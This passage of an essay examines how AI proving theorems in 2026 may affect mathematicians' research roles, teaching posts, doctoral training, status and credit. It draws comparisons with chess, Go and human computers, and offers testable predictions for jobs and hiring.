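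Häggström also considers whether mathematics could survive as an art. He doubts it, because only specialists in the same subfield can appreciate a beautiful new proof, and taxpayers already object to subsidising opera, which has a far larger audience. Even if mathematics did as well as chess, most mathematicians would lose their jobs, because by his estimate orders of magnitude more people earn a good living from mathematics than from chess.

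### Borretti's list of jobs that won't last

Mathematicians have suggested many things they could do once AI proves the theorems. The programmer Fernando Borretti went through these suggestions in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* (2026), written the day after OpenAI's ten results in August, and expects AI to take over every one:

- People could direct the AI. He thinks its taste in problems will become better than theirs, so a person who points the way will get worse results than one who only pays for the computing.
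- People could teach what AI discovers, or decide how to organise it into theories. He thinks AI will be better at both.
- People could study the results for themselves. This works until the newest mathematics is so far from the basics that nobody can reach it in a lifetime.
- People could supply the understanding. He thinks nobody will need it, because AI will use the new mathematics for science and then for engineering, and firms that insist on human understanding will lose to firms that don't.

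Borretti admits he wrote all this with more certainty than he feels. The earlier cases most strongly support his prediction about directing AI, since people can no longer improve a chess engine's play by directing it. But in the TASTE test of research proposals, the best model was still well behind the experts, so in late 2026 people probably had better judgement than AI about what to study.

The point about lifetimes is weaker, because mathematicians simplify existing results as well as adding new ones. OpenAI's August results included a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite structure can approximate. The AI had connected earlier papers by the mathematicians Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly published a simpler and more general account, according to the Washington Post. A student could start from their paper. But Borretti may still be right if AI produces results faster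 than people simplify them.

Competition between firms also doesn't determine what universities will do. A university won't go bankrupt if its mathematicians are slow to understand things, though a government might stop funding those mathematicians.

Borretti also doubts that many people would keep doing mathematics as a hobby, because he thinks very few can keep up any activity for long without feeling useful or having others take an interest. Amateur chess players have clubs, ratings and opponents of their own strength, but amateur mathematicians have much less of this and would have to build it.

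### Moving the line between research and routine

Many mathematicians expect to respond to AI as they did when computers took over algebra, by handing over the routine part and working on something harder. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, published in August, draws on interviews with more than 20 of them at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected people to supply new theories while AI filled in the technical details. As AI improved, he said, "we'll redefine what are technical details". Jordan Ellenberg had likewise predicted in a 2014 book that mathematicians would reclassify whatever machines took over as "computation".

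This describes what happened when Langley's engineers handed over their arithmetic, though it can sound like changing the standard after the fact. If mathematicians have always valued a calculation less once a machine could do it, they can do so again without losing anything they cared about.

Jacob Tsimerman, another of the 2026 medallists, thinks the retreat has a predictable end. He told Understanding AI that when AI could talk, people expected it would never do mathematics, and that when it could win contests, they expected it would never do research. He announced at the congress that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety.

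Later events support Tsimerman's view. Leading models had struggled with arithmetic three years before the congress, but by November one had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is much more than a technical detail. Deng's division of labour could still hold if AI remains poor at building theories, but it now describes much less of mathematicians' work than it did in July.

### When understanding is the product

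A stronger reply is that proving theorems was never the real purpose of mathematics. William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly, and he used his own career as a warning. As a young man he proved a string of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but he explained his ideas poorly, and other mathematicians left the field.

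Tao lists five stages of mathematical progress. Somebody has to find a proof, verify it, explain it clearly, persuade other mathematicians to absorb it, and work it into the textbooks. Solving problems was a good measure of progress while it usually led to the other stages. When AI makes proofs plentiful, the later stages become the bottleneck. Tao therefore proposes that mathematicians should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He regards a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

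In his lecture at the congress, Tao warned that such a proof of a major result was "very, very close". It arrived four months later, and by his rule the Riemann hypothesis still needs work. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) illustrates the potential value of that work with a historical example. Mathematicians have essentially forgotten Niels Abel's original proof that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, but Évariste Galois's way of thinking about such equations transformed algebra.

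Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagines a library with a proof of every theorem and excellent guides who can find and explain any proof. He thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and would immediately start asking questions. Madore (2026) similarly writes in *Letter to a worried student* that computers can't do our understanding for us.

I find this convincing as a reason to do mathematics, but less so as a reason for anyone to pay a mathematician's salary. If the library's guides explain everything well, its readers don't need human teachers. They read for their own satisfaction, as amateurs play chess, and Häggström's objection about small audiences applies to them. Litt himself gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics" at an OpenAI meeting in August. In the worst case he described, AI produces so much research that nobody has much reason to keep human experts, though he considers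 that unlikely.

Understanding has a practical use in checking that a formal statement means what a customer wanted, or that a theorem applies to a real bridge. That is a good reason to pay some experts, but perhaps far fewer than universities employ now.

People might also find the new proofs hard to absorb. In *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs* (June 2026), Isabel Dahlgren noted that most of Stockfish's moves look normal to experts, so she expected AI proofs to remain understandable too. She also thought that AI companies would need experts to digest their results, which would create jobs. The Riemann proof is so far a bad sign for her first prediction, and Go players still can't say what general principles lie behind their engines' moves. But mathematicians have an advantage over Go players, who get only a win rate from their engines, because a proof contains the reasons for its conclusion,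 however badly arranged.

### The lecturer's salary

Most academic mathematicians teach, and this may protect their jobs better than any argument about research. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (March 2026), Jeremy Avigad, who directs an American institute for computer-aided mathematics, writes that universities employ mathematicians because some students major in the subject and many more take mathematics courses for degrees in engineering, business or computer science. If he is right, universities would still need people to teach mathematics even if AI took over all of the research.

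Avigad doesn't expect the protection to last. Students can already use AI to do the kind of homework he and his colleagues have set for decades. An engineering department that wants its students to solve problems with AI may decide to teach them itself. He finds the survival of professional chess "small comfort", because schools don't require children to play chess for 13 years and few people can make a living teaching it.

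He wrote in March that AI would soon prove theorems better than people, and results since then have confirmed his prediction. There is less evidence for his fear about teaching, and he didn't expect demand to disappear suddenly. In August he wrote in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026) that the people he talks to worry less about losing their jobs than about what doing mathematics will feel like.

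Teaching also protects lecturers better than it protects research. A university could keep its calculus courses, staff them with people who only teach, and let its research groups shrink.

### What AI had not yet done

The security researcher Bruce Schneier and a co-author gave a different reason for calm in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (August 2026). They divided AI's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. The unit distance result was a new use, since it applied algebraic number theory to a problem where nobody had thought to try it. They had not seen AI build a substantial new theory, and they judged AI "nowhere near as capable" as an experienced academic mathematician.

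The essay's examples included an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. At the time, the attempt had produced only a new finding on a related problem. Three months later Claude and Alpöge had the proof, so the essay's judgement about solving problems is out of date.

Its narrower claim about theories is still open. In March Tao said that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Nobody has understood enough of the 17 million lines to tell whether they contain something of the sort or Tao was wrong about what the problem needed. Schneier and his co-author expected AI to learn to build theories "sooner rather than later", so even they thought mathematicians would keep that role only temporarily.

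### Research tasks compared with the three cases

Research includes several kinds of work, and no single comparison fits all of them. The table classifies six tasks by who pays for them and how easily someone can check the result.

| Task | Who pays, and for what | How cheaply someone can check it | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Funders and companies, for results that turn out to matter | Expensive, and it may take years | People who directed chess engines |
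| Proving | Universities and funders, for correct theorems | Cheap, once an expert has confirmed the formal statement | Human computers |
| Experimenting | Companies and funders, for measured results | Cheap if a program can score them, expensive if someone has to repeat laboratory work | Human computers |
| Checking | Journals, though most referees work unpaid, for confidence in a result | Expensive without a formal proof, since a second expert has to repeat it | Katherine Johnson rechecking Glenn's trajectory |
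| Explaining | Universities and publishers, for readers who understand | Slow, because readers have to try using the idea | Go teachers and chess commentators |
| Teaching | Students, parents and governments, for skills and degrees | Cheap in a supervised exam, hard with homework | Chess coaches |

AI has advanced fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, because developers can train a model on millions of attempts if a program can score each one. Proving is also the clearest example of instrumental work among the six.

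None of the work in the table is purely performance. Teaching and explaining come closest, but people don't pay to watch mathematicians prove lemmas. Häggström's doubts about the chess comparison therefore seem right to me.

Research may reorganize more slowly than work did in the three cases, because a university pays a professor one salary for all six tasks. It can't stop paying for proofs and keep paying for lectures at a lower price. The Army, in contrast, could move trajectory calculations to ENIAC as soon as the machine was ready.

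Other sciences should follow mathematics, starting with those whose results are easiest to check. On this view, software and machine learning come early, and subjects that need slow laboratory or field work come later. But Epoch's test suggests that easy checking isn't enough. The agents could measure how well their training methods worked, but still didn't find a good one.

### Doctoral places and jobs in 2026

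In November 2026 Dartmouth College paused admissions to its doctoral programme in mathematics for 2027–28. It will not read the applications it had already received. The programme normally takes seven to nine students a year, and the department's professors learned of the decision on 6 November, according to 孙滔 (2026), a reporter for China Science Daily. The college's official reason is a review of the department.

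Money explains at least as much as AI does. Dartmouth is trying to cut its spending by $50 million (D'Agostino 2026, *It Is a Small Math Program*). A Dartmouth mathematics professor who spoke anonymously to 孙滔 pointed first to weaker federal support for theoretical research and to the college's new priorities. The professor also thought AI was undermining the traditional doctorate, and estimated that training one student for five years costs at least $500,000.

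George Washington University paused five doctoral programmes for 2026–27, including mathematics, because it was short of money for its existing students. It plans to offer fully funded places in mathematics again for autumn 2027. At 55 American research universities, doctoral admissions across all subjects fell by 15% in autumn 2026. Universities make most of those offers by April, before the first of the year's famous AI proofs, so the proofs can't have caused much of the fall.

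There is better evidence that AI has changed what young mathematicians want. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and early October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Only 9% had become more likely to stay, according to Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026), which also gives these figures from the survey's charts:

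| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a tenure-track job | 76% | 7% |
| Motivation to do research | 77% | 10% |

The survey spread through email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and the researchers warn against treating the results as rigorous. Almost all the replies came before OpenAI's October release, and all of them came before the Riemann proof. The survey also recorded people's intentions rather than actual departures, and some respondents planned to carry on and change careers only if they had to.

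Several respondents worried about funding. One imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI and a $40,000 postdoc. Heavy AI use now costs far more than $2,000. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. But prices may fall, and the administrator might not compare the quality. Two people interviewed by Understanding AI pointed to a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study.

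Universities make most academic appointments in the spring, so the first hiring season after these results will not finish until 2027. The clearest sign so far of what journals may face is a backlog on sites such as the Erdős problems database. Tao reports that these sites have dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check.

### Predictions for jobs and training

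If mathematics follows human computing, applicants will suffer before professors do. Dryden shrank its computing staff by not replacing women who left, and universities are even more likely to shrink this way because of tenure. Suppose 3% of mathematicians leave each year and universities replace only half of them. Openings halve immediately, but after ten years the number of mathematicians has fallen by only 14%. I therefore expect research posts for new PhDs to decline before teaching posts do.

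A clearly steeper fall in advertised research posts in mathematics by 2028 than in other subjects with similar funding would support the prediction. The comparison matters because universities are cutting everywhere. The prediction is wrong if mathematics posts fall no faster than posts in, say, theoretical physics did before AI could do much theoretical physics, or if they grow because companies pay experts to digest proofs.

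Go is the best guide to doctoral training. Professionals now train with engines and have improved most at the part of the game they can memorise. Doctoral students face a similar risk, because AI can do the small, tractable problems that supervisors used to give beginners. One survey respondent got a first paper and a mentor by working through tedious calculations for an older student. A supervisor could now get the same calculations from a model in an afternoon, and the student would learn nothing from them.

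Some departments will probably respond by testing students without AI. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch of MIT want universities to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. In September, Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) brought together 24 mathematicians to recommend changes to doctoral programmes. This prediction will have failed if, by 2030, most leading departments still award doctorates mainly on written work done with unrestricted AI.

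Departments that change their exams would still need to test whether students have kept their skills. They could give each year's students a few proofs with planted errors to check without AI. If students found steadily fewer errors from year to year, that would confirm Bainbridge's fear that the first supervisors' successors can't supervise, while stable scores would be good evidence against it.

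### Predictions for status and credit

In chess and Go, experts lost authority to engines but kept their titles and fans. Mathematicians have few fans, and much of their status comes from being the first to prove something. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote in May that the era of having one's name "forever associated with a particular theorem" might be nearly over. If he is right, status should move towards people who explain proofs or propose theories that others use, as Tao hopes. If the next Fields Medals, due in 2030, still go mainly to people who solved hard problems first, status won't have moved much.

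Losing that role may drive people away even while there are jobs, as it helped to drive Lee Sedol out of Go. *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous post on the blog Proofs and Prompts, describes a student's decision to leave mathematics after a doctorate for similar reasons. The student writes that the profession is turning into something unrecognisable, and that this, rather than job security or AI's superior ability, is the reason for leaving. If many others feel this way, departments will lose good applicants for posts they still want to fill. If the number and quality of applicants hold up through 2028, the survey overstated the problem.

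Disputes over credit have already begun. Volunteers had spent almost two years preparing a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions when a company called Math Inc. secretly finished it with an AI agent. Most of the volunteers were early in their careers, and they feared that the company would take the credit and that nobody would tidy up the code. Avigad reports that the company then agreed to credit them and help improve the code. In the survey, one respondent described a visiting student who heard about a laboratory's unsolved problem and later sent its leader an AI-generated proof, without having mentioned plans to attempt one.

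The Leiden Declaration, the open letter on AI and mathematics, reserves credit for people but doesn't settle how much credit a person deserves for a proof by Claude. In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its president explained that the institute had written the rules before AI (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

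In correspondence chess, ten players with strong engines shared a world title. This suggests that publication lists won't distinguish between mathematicians either if any competent one can get good theorems from the same models. The lists may instead show who could afford the best models, which worried one survey respondent. Among respondents with a subscription, 62% paid for it themselves.

Hiring committees will then need evidence of what candidates can do unaided, just as Go organisers needed cameras to check that players were unaided. I expect long interviews at the blackboard to count for more and papers to count for less. If the number of papers a candidate had published still predicted who got jobs in 2029 as well as it did in 2025, that would count against this prediction.

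### Is there a next task?

The human computers who did best moved into work that the machines created but couldn't do, such as programming. This is the most hopeful but least certain part of the comparison for mathematicians.

The next task could be deciding which problems matter, confirming that formal statements mean the right thing, or turning 17 million lines of code into ideas that people can use. Somebody has to do this work, and the need for it grows with AI's output, as Langley's need for programmers grew with its computers. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (2026), Brune and van Erven, who lead a Dutch group on AI and mathematics, put digesting and explaining results at the centre of the subject and insist that humans must remain responsible for understanding them.

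But Langley had money for the new work because its engineers needed the programs. Nobody has yet promised to pay mathematicians on a similar scale to digest AI proofs. The work may also go to different people, as programming mostly did at Dryden. Somebody who is excellent at finding proofs may be mediocre at explaining other people's. One survey respondent said they might prefer to leave rather than do the "maximum AI" version of mathematics.

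Time is the larger problem. Langley's human computers had two decades to adapt, and programming remained human work for far longer. People directed chess engines usefully for about ten years. AI went from struggling with arithmetic to the Riemann hypothesis in little more than three years. An American doctorate takes about five, so a student who starts one in 2027 to prepare for the next task needs that task to remain a human job until at least 2032, and then for long enough to have a career.

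In late 2026, models still explained proofs badly and judged research proposals worse than experts did. Neither weakness has an obvious permanent cause, so the evidence doesn't show that people will stay better at this work. If a model starts to beat experts at choosing between proposals, and mathematicians come to prefer its explanations to their colleagues', mathematicians will have lost the advantage that human computers had when they became programmers.
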